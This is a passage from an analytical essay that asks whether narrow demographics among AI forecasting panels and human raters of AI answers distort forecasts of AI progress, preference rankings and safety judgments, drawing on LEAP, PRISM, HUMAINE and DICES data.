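| Living in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |
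| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Working at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |

Men and women took part at about the same rate, but participation differed widely by community and employer. According to the selection-ratio formula, people with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as people without such ties. Many members of the movement worry about AI, though the table's definition of ties includes even people whose employer has had funding from the movement. Staff of top AI labs were only 0.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else. These ratios are rough because some participants came from later rounds of invitations and from referrals. Among the people on LEAP's lists, 11 percent of policy professionals took part, compared with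 only 3.5 percent of industry professionals.

Comparable figures for the other communities are scarce. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) analysed 435,259 predictions by 12,795 Metaculus users, but records of predictions and outcomes don't show forecasters' sex, country or education. AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, asked participants in its forecasting survey how long they had worked in AI and how worried they were about it. These factors may affect forecasts more directly than demographics do.

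### A thousand forecasters can be worth ten

Suppose *n* people predict a number whose true value is θ. Person *i* predicts $x_i$, and the crowd forecast *c* is the mean of the predictions. Then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-c)^2$$

The squared error of a crowd's average prediction equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. Like Meng's, this is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any group and any question.

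Suppose an AI model scores 70 on a test and three people had predicted 40, 50 and 60. Their average squared error is 467 and the variance of their predictions is 67, so the crowd's squared error is the difference, 400, and its forecast of 50 is 20 points too low. If someone who predicts 100 replaces the person who predicted 40, the average squared error is still 467, because both are wrong by 30 points. But the variance rises to 467, and the crowd's forecast is exactly 70. The newcomer helps because their error is in the opposite direction, so a newcomer from another country who also predicted 40 would not have changed the forecast.

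A second formula gives the cost of errors that run together. If every forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two forecasters' errors have correlation *r*, the error of their mean has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

Independent forecasters would achieve the same precision with a smaller crowd, whose size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

A panel of 1,000 forecasters with a correlation of 0.1 is equivalent to 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10, independent forecasters. A panel of 100 with the same correlation is equivalent to about 9, so the other 900 add less than one. Halving the correlation to 0.05 would double the effective number for the panel of 1,000 to about 20.

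Even this is optimistic, because it covers only errors that vary from one question to the next. If forecasters are too low on every question about AI, recruiting more of them won't reduce the shortfall. Adding less skilled forecasters can also make the combined forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest between AI forecasting programs and ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best programs finished only 0.26 points behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind.

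### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, superforecasters and experts in relevant fields, made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

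| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups put most of their probability on slower progress, and the superforecasters did so on all four questions more strongly than the experts.

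However, the four misses are less damning than they look, because all four outcomes depend on how fast language models improve. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would give a joint probability of about 1 in 32,000. If one burst of progress produced them all, the joint probability could be as high as the lowest of the four, 2.3 percent. For the experts, the corresponding range is 0.2 to 8.6 percent. The table may therefore reflect little more than one surprise, shared by every participant.

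The same people erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change in both fields than the superforecasters did, so they were closer on AI and further off on climate. Over all 38 questions, the best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be chance.

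Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the equivalent of dropping from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so some of their errors cancelled. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat a rule assuming no change, and it didn't clearly beat a rule that extended the current trend. The correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks was close to zero, so accuracy didn't identify whom to trust about the distant future.

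### A standing panel of experts

By November 2025, LEAP had collected forecasts from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It had also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whom Murphy and colleagues weighted to match American adults. Carelessness probably doesn't explain LEAP's misses, because the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, received about $167 for it, and could win prizes for accuracy.

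The four kinds of expert gave much the same forecasts. In its announcement of the first results, the Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of expert groups on every question about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters were indistinguishable from experts on 69 percent of forecasts. They expected less progress than experts on 26 percent and more on 4 percent. The public expected less progress than experts in 71 percent of cases.

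In August and September 2025, the panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Only one had a recognised solution. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

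One such event doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because something with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five. A quarter of the experts had also put the chance by 2030 at 50 percent or more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that the question counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute recognises the solution, at least two years after publication. A solution published in September 2026 therefore cannot qualify before September 2028. So although the forecast for 2027 underestimated what AI could do, it will probably look too high when the question is scored.

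Late in 2025 the panel predicted the best score AI would reach on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent means five. A reader of the results pointed out that the leading earlier models had together already solved three, though none had solved more than one.

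The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, produced a similar case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. The record at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median predictions for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

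The same wave repeated a question from 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 stands for a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 for a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Some individual forecasts moved more than these averages, with 15 percent of participants raising theirs by more than a point and 11 percent lowering theirs by as much.

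The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected agreement by 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at about 40 percent. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

That question resolves by a vote of the panel. Forecasts generally don't need a representative group, but this outcome depends on who is on the panel in future years. LEAP's first report caused confusion with a similar question. It said the average expert gave a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, when participants had predicted the share of panellists who would choose that description. Readers objected, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised the wording, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

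Later waves have mostly asked questions that will take years to resolve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters also gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The only reason this didn't count was that the company had already released them. The tenth wave, in June and July, asked about benefits. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts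 and superforecasters again closely agreed, both predicting that American chatbot users would want about $450 to give up AI for a month.

### Misses that show up early

Some of the apparent bias comes from when people check. A question such as "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve yes on any day, but can resolve no only at the end of 2030, so anyone who checks such questions in 2026 sees only the ones that resolved yes. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* measured this effect on Metaculus, where 35 of 2,018 events had happened ahead of their scheduled date. Including those 35 made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent at the same forecasts.

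This problem could affect LEAP's weakest-looking forecasts, which are those for LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks. They drew attention because AI soon passed the experts' median forecast for 2026 on the first and came close to it on the second, whereas a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong before its deadline. The tournament's questions about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are safer evidence, because they concern the best score on a set date and resolve then, however well the models have done.

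An older set of questions also shows that the direction of the errors depends on the subject. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that users had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. The users' sex and nationality can't by themselves explain why the same community erred in opposite directions on different subjects.

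Crowds also do not generally underestimate how much will happen. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million prediction-market contracts and found that events happened about as often as the markets predicted. For example, events with a market probability of 30 percent happened about 30 percent of the time. But that result is an average over twelve subject areas, so a crowd can match it while giving AI events probabilities that are too low for several years running, if its errors in other areas balance out.

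### Would a more representative panel have done better?

If the makeup of LEAP's panel had caused its low forecasts, giving more weight to underrepresented groups should have raised them. Murphy and colleagues weighted the experts by age, gender, continent, education, experience, employer and ties to Effective Altruism, and no result changed substantially. Reducing the share of experts with those ties from 28 to 12 percent also made no meaningful difference.

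The imbalance between men and women among the experts cannot be the main cause of at least one miss. About 78 percent of the experts are men. With equal numbers of men and women, the average forecast would shift by 0.28 times the gap between the women's average and the men's. Raising the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast from 14 to 33 percent would therefore need a gap of 68 points. If the medians are treated as averages, the men's average forecast would have to be slightly below zero.

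However, weighting only makes the participants resemble LEAP's own list of targets, which was 77 percent male and 60 percent North American. It can't add the views of a group missing from that list. There may be such a group with different expectations, since researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier in the AI Impacts survey. A panel with more of them might have been less surprised by the past two years, but it is unknown whether they would have been more accurate on questions that have now resolved.

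The public sample is much closer to the population and mostly expected less progress. For 2030, the median member of the public predicted a score of 50 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the median expert predicted 75 percent. On METR's measure, the public expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2037, experts in 2030 and superforecasters in 2028. Replacing the experts with a cross-section of Americans would have made forecasts of AI's abilities lower still. But the public differs from the experts in both knowledge and demographics, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

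No published study appears to isolate the effect of demographic diversity on the accuracy of AI forecasts. Such a study would need to vary the mix of sexes or countries while keeping knowledge and method the same. For example, it could give matched groups the same briefing and score their errors once the answers were known. Researchers could start with data from LEAP, which records its participants' traits, reasons and accuracy.

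### Interest, stakes and habits

Enthusiasm for AI among participants can't explain why forecasts were too low, because people who are keen on AI are more likely to join an AI forecasting project, and that should push forecasts up. It may even have reduced the error. AI Digest (2025) recruited 421 people through Twitter, its mailing list and personal networks around the end of 2024. They expected models to close most of the gap with human performance on several tests within a year. By April 2025, models had covered about half the distance to the group's median forecast on a test of using a computer. But the group underestimated progress in mathematics. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the record on FrontierMath rose from 2 percent to 24 percent, which was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

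Professional stakes might bias forecasts in either direction, since AI companies gain from high expectations while researchers and forecasters might prefer to think their own skills are hard to replace. The four professions in LEAP differed so little that employment can't account for much of the panel's error, although only 20 of the 339 experts worked for the five leading AI companies. The heads of those companies expected far more than the panel. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which proved too early. Superforecasters also have a stake. After LEAP's fifth wave asked when AI would overtake them, their company, Good Judgment, objected to how the results were summarised in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, though this isn't evidence that the forecasts themselves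 were biased.

Reliance on base rates fits the record better. A base rate is how often something has happened in the past, a sensible starting point when the world changes slowly. In the Millennium Prize question, many people with low forecasts argued that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. People with high forecasts mostly ignored this or argued that AI had changed the odds. Superforecasters may be especially prone to caution because they earned the title mainly on geopolitical questions, where things often stay as they are. The same caution would explain why they came closer than the experts on climate technology and did worse on AI. They can still learn, though, and between 2025 and 2026 they raised their estimates of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts did.

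### The same reading

LEAP's written reasons offer the most direct evidence about the role of information. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem and might need a year or a year and a half. People with high forecasts often cited this, while those with low forecasts generally didn't mention it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious". Hassabis had a stake in the matter, but he was closer to the truth, as a rival company produced a solution 20 months after his prediction.

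Mayland, who gave a 40 percent chance by 2030, called the statement the biggest influence on his forecast. He was surprised that others hadn't made more of it and suggested that some might never have seen it. People may choose a number first and justify it afterward, so this doesn't prove that the statement caused the difference. But forecasters in the same profession cited different facts and reached different numbers, while the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters for 2030 were almost identical, at 20.4 and 20.5 percent.

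Organisers can also introduce a shared error by giving participants a starting figure that is too low, which misleads everyone who trusts it, whatever their background. LEAP told participants that generative AI assisted 2 percent of American work hours, a figure from an early version of a paper whose later version implied about 4.1 percent. AI Digest told its participants that the best result on a cybersecurity test was 35 percent when a government institute had already measured 45 percent.

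Forecasters also err in the same direction when they share an assumption about how fast AI improves. Going from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to the 3.4 hours experts predicted for the end of the year implies that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubles about every seven months. METR had published that long-run rate in 2025, and many participants had probably seen it. Superforecasters and the public predicted nearly the same rate, and the first new measurement already showed almost all the growth expected for the year.

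AI models may now be adding to the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) uses Metaculus questions to test whether models pass their errors on to forecasters. It builds on work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that institutions relying on one model all make that model's mistakes and lose the benefit of deciding separately. AI agents also make forecasts themselves, and in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, as de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. If many of those agents run on the same few models, adding more of them may do little to raise the effective number of forecasters.

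## Do raters from different backgrounds judge AI answers differently?

To find out whether a narrow pool of raters distorts the ratings, researchers have to ask other people, because shared tastes can't be checked against events the way forecasts can. Several large projects have recruited varied raters and recorded who gave each rating. Average differences between groups are mostly modest, though they can be large on subjects such as race, and people within the same group disagree a great deal.

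### Who does the rating

In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the judgments of roughly 40 contractors. Some platforms that supply such workers now have tens of thousands of them, but outsiders know little about who they are. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) review the public reporting and report that large AI companies staff much of the work through outside vendors, some of which charge far more than they pay their workers. Public sources typically don't show whether the people who label violent or abusive material also compare ordinary answers, how vendors assign tasks, or what each rater has seen before.

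The preference data available to researchers usually contain the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, often with a time stamp, but don't reliably identify the rater. Without rater identities, an analyst cannot compare groups or even tell how many people produced the ratings.

Public ranking sites have a similar gap. Chatbot Arena shows visitors two answers from unnamed models and ranks the models by the visitors' votes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* notes that these voters are anonymous and self-selected. Most information about raters' backgrounds therefore comes from research projects that hire raters and question them. Many of these projects recruit through Prolific, a company that connects researchers with paid online participants, so even their most varied samples include only people who signed up to take part in studies.

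### Different topics, different rankings

PRISM is the most geographically broad of these projects. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. These included samples of 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States that roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. All participants spoke English, and the full sample still leaned White, Western and educated.

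Most participants held six conversations with AI models: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see.

Groups differed in what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70 percent of the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether traits such as age and religion predicted who raised each topic. After they controlled for conversation type, 11 percent of the associations were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1 percent. Women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did. Black participants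 raised climate change less often than White participants did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

These differences matter whenever raters write their own prompts. A pool with few older people will produce few comparisons on the subjects older people care about, even if older and younger people would judge each answer the same way.

The models' rankings also changed from region to region. Compared with the overall order of the 21 models, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among American participants, a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model gained seven in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, because when Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the samples often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. Rankings also depended on the subject. Zephyr did well in controversial conversations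 and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Rankings could therefore differ between regions because participants asked about different things, though Kirk and colleagues limited this by comparing people who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes HUMAINE, a project that covers only Britain and the United States but is much larger. Its 23,404 participants compared 28 models. The researchers recruited 22 groups, each defined by country and by an age range, an ethnicity or a political affiliation. Each participant chose a subject, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and picked a winner or declared a tie. Because one person can be young, Hispanic and a Democrat, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the separate contributions of age, ethnicity and politics.

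Age divided the raters most.

| Trait | Average change in a model's rank, out of 28 places |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 |

Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won overall, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models, and ranked first among older people in both countries. A company that tested these models only on young Americans would therefore have picked a different winner. Older people also declared more ties, in 12.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 9.7 percent among the youngest group.

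Rank changes make these differences look larger than they are. Many models had nearly equal scores, so a slight change in taste could move one several places. But noise probably doesn't explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity, since every group supplied a similar number of comparisons, between 1,848 and 2,636. Topic choice might explain part of it, because HUMAINE's participants picked their own topics, and older participants in PRISM favoured different topics from younger ones. HUMAINE also didn't recruit by gender or education, so it cannot show that age matters more than those do. All three of its authors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in the finding that the choice of raters matters. They have released the data, so others can check the result.

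Comparisons across cultures are also difficult because a language model's answers to the same prompt tend to be much alike, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports. Raters with different values may then have nothing to disagree about, because none of the answers reflects the difference. The paper introduces Community Alignment, a dataset in which raters compare answers that a model generated to differ from one another. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, such as Hindi and Portuguese, and at least ten people rated answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore directly compare people who saw the same prompt, which is rarely possible with PRISM because its participants wrote their own prompts.

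### What counts as unsafe

Safety ratings allow a cleaner comparison, because every rater can judge the same conversations. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations, and the researchers excluded 19 raters for careless work. The remaining 104 were 57 women and 47 men, with 13 to 25 people in each of five ethnic groups. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" meant that the rater had judged the conversation unsafe. In the other part, raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings.

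In one conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70 percent of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. Differences by age and gender were smaller. In the oldest group, 67 percent called it unsafe, compared with 55 percent in the youngest. Among women, 61 percent did, compared with 55 percent of men.

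The 34-point gap between Black and White raters is large, but each group had so few people that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 60 points. Homan and colleagues also chose this conversation as an illustration from a set of 350, a few of which would show a gap this wide by luck. Given the history of lynching, luck is a less convincing explanation here than it would be for a conversation about an everyday topic.

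Across all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, neither ethnicity nor gender made a clear difference alone, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to rate a conversation safe, and East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to rate one unsafe. Age had a clear effect, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. According to one passage, each older generation gave about 35 percent fewer safe ratings, but according to the discussion, younger raters were more likely to see a conversation as unsafe.

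Some of the most striking results depend on very few people. The study had only ten Indigenous raters. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20 percent for benign conversations to 53 percent for extreme ones, while for White raters it rose by only 11 points. Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education appeared 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call a conversation unsafe, but the credible interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes 1, or no difference.

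DICES also provides less evidence about differences between countries than its design suggests. Homan and colleagues included ethnicity in their models but not the country where the rater lives. They estimate that a South Asian rater had a 63 percent chance of calling a conversation safe in the first phase of the project and an 11 percent chance in the third. However, the third phase had more harmful conversations and no raters in India, so the drop may have little to do with ethnicity.

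Google's own safety experts also disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 percent of the 350 conversations. In 30 percent, the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe"; the reverse happened in only 4 percent. The experts were stricter even though one "yes" out of 16 answers made a conversation unsafe, a rule that should have made the crowd stricter. For a company deciding who should judge safety, the choice between specialists and the public may matter more than the public's exact demographic mix.

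### How much of the variation is demographic?

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) notes that many studies show that raters' traits affect their ratings but often don't measure how much of the overall variation those traits explain. Ratings vary because some answers are better than others, some raters are harsher than others, individual raters react differently to particular answers, and people are inconsistent. Demographic traits can explain some of the differences in harshness and in reactions to particular answers.

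Homan and colleagues analyzed safety ratings in the DICES dataset. A statistical model that used only the identities of the rater and the conversation explained 58.8 percent of the variation in ratings. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of the project raised the figure only to 60.4 percent.

Demographics could explain more than 1.6 percent of the variation, because the first model already gave each rater a personal level of harshness, which includes any effect of that rater's background. Adding background as a separate variable therefore mostly reassigns variation that the model had already explained. Without any information about the individual rater or conversation, demographic traits and the phase together explained 28.1 percent. The phase had the largest effect, partly because the third phase had more unsafe conversations, so demographics alone explain less than 28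 percent, but these figures don't show how much less.

About 40 percent of the variation remained unexplained. It includes both raters' genuine reactions to particular conversations and inconsistency in their judgments. DICES cannot separate the two because that would require the same person to judge the same conversation more than once.

Raters differ even more when they judge emotional support. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated advice from people and from AI on overall quality and three kinds of empathy: understanding someone's feelings (cognitive), sharing them (emotional) and wanting to help (motivational).

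| What people rated | Share of variation due to the rater | Share due to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 25.5% | 18.1% |
| Cognitive empathy | 18.1% | 11.4% |
| Emotional empathy | 31.0% | 10.9% |
| Motivational empathy | 27.3% | 8.4% |

On every measure, ratings depended more on the rater than on the text. The effect of the rater covers all differences between raters, including personality and habits in using a rating scale, so demographics can account for only part of it.

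*iNews* (2025) gives a higher estimate of how much known traits can capture, though for emotional reactions to news rather than AI answers. The news item alone explained 13.1 percent of the variation in how strongly people reacted. Adding an extensive set of personal characteristics raised this to 28.6 percent, and using each person's identity instead raised it to 31.7 percent, so the characteristics captured about five-sixths of what identity added. That share may be too high, because a long list of traits can come close to identifying each individual. The list also covers more than the age, gender and ethnicity that rating projects usually record.

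The best evidence on how consistent individual raters are comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries about two years after the original study. Each participant talked with four unnamed models at once, scored every conversation out of 100 and also ranked the four models. The model with the highest score was the one the participant ranked first in only 68.8 percent of trials, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Tied scores may explain some of the mismatches, but if people are this inconsistent within a few minutes, some of the disagreement between any two raters must also be noise.

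Participants in the same study also seemed to share many preferences. They scored a model trained on their own earlier ratings only about 1.5 points higher than a model trained on everyone's ratings. The models were small and had limited data on each person, so this doesn't prove that people want nearly the same thing. One shared preference was for longer answers. Each extra 100 characters in an opening reply raised its odds of being chosen by 57 percent.

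### Groups and individuals

Even a real difference between groups is a poor guide to what any one member will say. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average is known as the ecological fallacy. The lynching conversation has one of the widest gaps that Homan and colleagues report. Guessing that every Black rater will say "unsafe" and every White rater will not is correct for 32 of the 48 people, while guessing "unsafe" for everyone is correct for 25. Knowing a rater's ethnicity helps, but the guess is still wrong for one person in three.

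Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this on a much larger set of ratings in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 Americans would judge whether comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan were toxic. The basic version learned from about 22 ratings per person. A second version added components shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and a third did the same with randomly assigned groups. Accuracy barely changed. For women, the scores out of 100 were 62.2 for the basic version, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones, and no difference for any group was statistically significant.

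The result has the same limit as the DICES figures. The basic version already used each person's ratings of other comments, so the test measured whether demographics add anything to that record. A company that knows only a person's age and gender has no such record, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group traits can help as a starting estimate. Their data also covered toxicity in general, and they expect group membership to matter more when the comments are about the groups themselves.

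Earlier research supports that expectation. According to Homan and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found that raters' backgrounds and beliefs were related to how often they flagged anti-Black posts as offensive, but less closely related to how they judged posts that were merely vulgar. Similarly, PRISM's participants largely agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers are important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were far more divided about whether a model should align with their values (average 54, standard deviation 26).

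Averages over everyday conversations can hide these disputes. Participants sought information in about 72 percent of HUMAINE's conversations, and sport and cooking were among the most common subjects. Ethnicity had a small average effect on ratings, but ethnic groups could still differ widely on the few conversations that touched on race. When asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, participants declared a tie 65 percent of the time, probably because their conversations seldom raised those issues.

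A trait that explains little of the variation can also still change a result. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them say yes, with an average of $\bar{p}$. The share of the variation that group membership explains is

$$\frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

If 45 percent of one group and 55 percent of the other say yes, group membership explains just 1 percent of the variation in answers and is nearly useless for predicting an individual's answer. Yet the majorities of the two groups would disagree. In the lynching conversation, where 36 percent of White raters and 70 percent of Black raters said "unsafe", membership explains about 12 percent of the variation. At those rates, 43 percent of a pool with four White raters for every Black rater would call the conversation unsafe, compared with 53 percent of an evenly split pool.

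Demographics can therefore be a poor predictor of individual judgments even though the demographic makeup of a pool changes the overall result on contested questions. The change will be slight for most answers. The risk is greatest where groups disagree and opinion is closely divided, because a gap of a few points can then reverse the majority.

### Tired or distressed raters

Raters' judgments might also depend on their working conditions. Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that long or complex tasks tire raters and lead to more errors, and they recommend short sessions. Overly strict instructions can also make raters agree on something that few people believe. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers in Los Angeles defined violence on television so rigidly that their raters put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the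 crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Strict instructions could likewise hide a real difference between groups of raters.

Random errors from fatigue largely cancel out when many people rate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned with errors that don't cancel. They suggest that raters under sustained strain, for example after hours of reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a fraction *f* of the ratings come from people in that state, and the state changes the probability of choosing the comforting reply by δ, then the observed preference is

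$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the preference without strain. In one of their examples, strain affects 20 percent of the ratings and changes the probability by 15 points, which moves the overall result by 3 points.

Raters who share an employer, a schedule and regular exposure to disturbing material may also come to judge answers more alike. The formula for forecasters with correlated errors applies here too. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Agreement between raters would then be a poor check on quality, because people under the same strain could agree because of that strain rather than the quality of the answers.

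These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but have no ratings of their own. The evidence they cite of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has directly measured how closely coworkers' ratings correlate in RLHF. Testing their most direct prediction, that raters' preference for validating replies grows with exposure to distressing content, requires records that only companies and vendors hold. They accept that the hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions.

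Strain probably doesn't explain the age differences in HUMAINE, where the median session took about 15 minutes, or the regional differences in PRISM, where the task took about 70 minutes. PRISM participants' stated preferences also seem fairly durable. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants what they had written about ideal AI behaviour two years earlier, 92 percent said it still reflected their preferences, although 47 percent edited the text when given the chance. But it is easy to agree with one's own earlier statement, and in the original study, stated preferences were only weakly related to how people judged actual conversations.

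Commercial rating is more exposed to this problem. If a company's raters in one country all work for one vendor, an apparent difference between countries may come from pay, workload or instructions. The company could find out by randomly moving some raters to shorter shifts or less distressing material. Recruiting more people from that country through the same vendor would not separate these explanations.

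Existing data from DICES could partly test whether raters' judgments change over hours of work. Its American raters took a median of about two minutes per conversation, so judging all 350 meant nearly 12 hours of work on deliberately provocative material. The public dataset includes the time of every response and an expert's rating of how harmful each conversation was, so an analyst could compare conversations of similar severity and check whether raters became stricter or more lenient over time. This would cover only safety judgments, so a preference for comforting replies would need a separate test.

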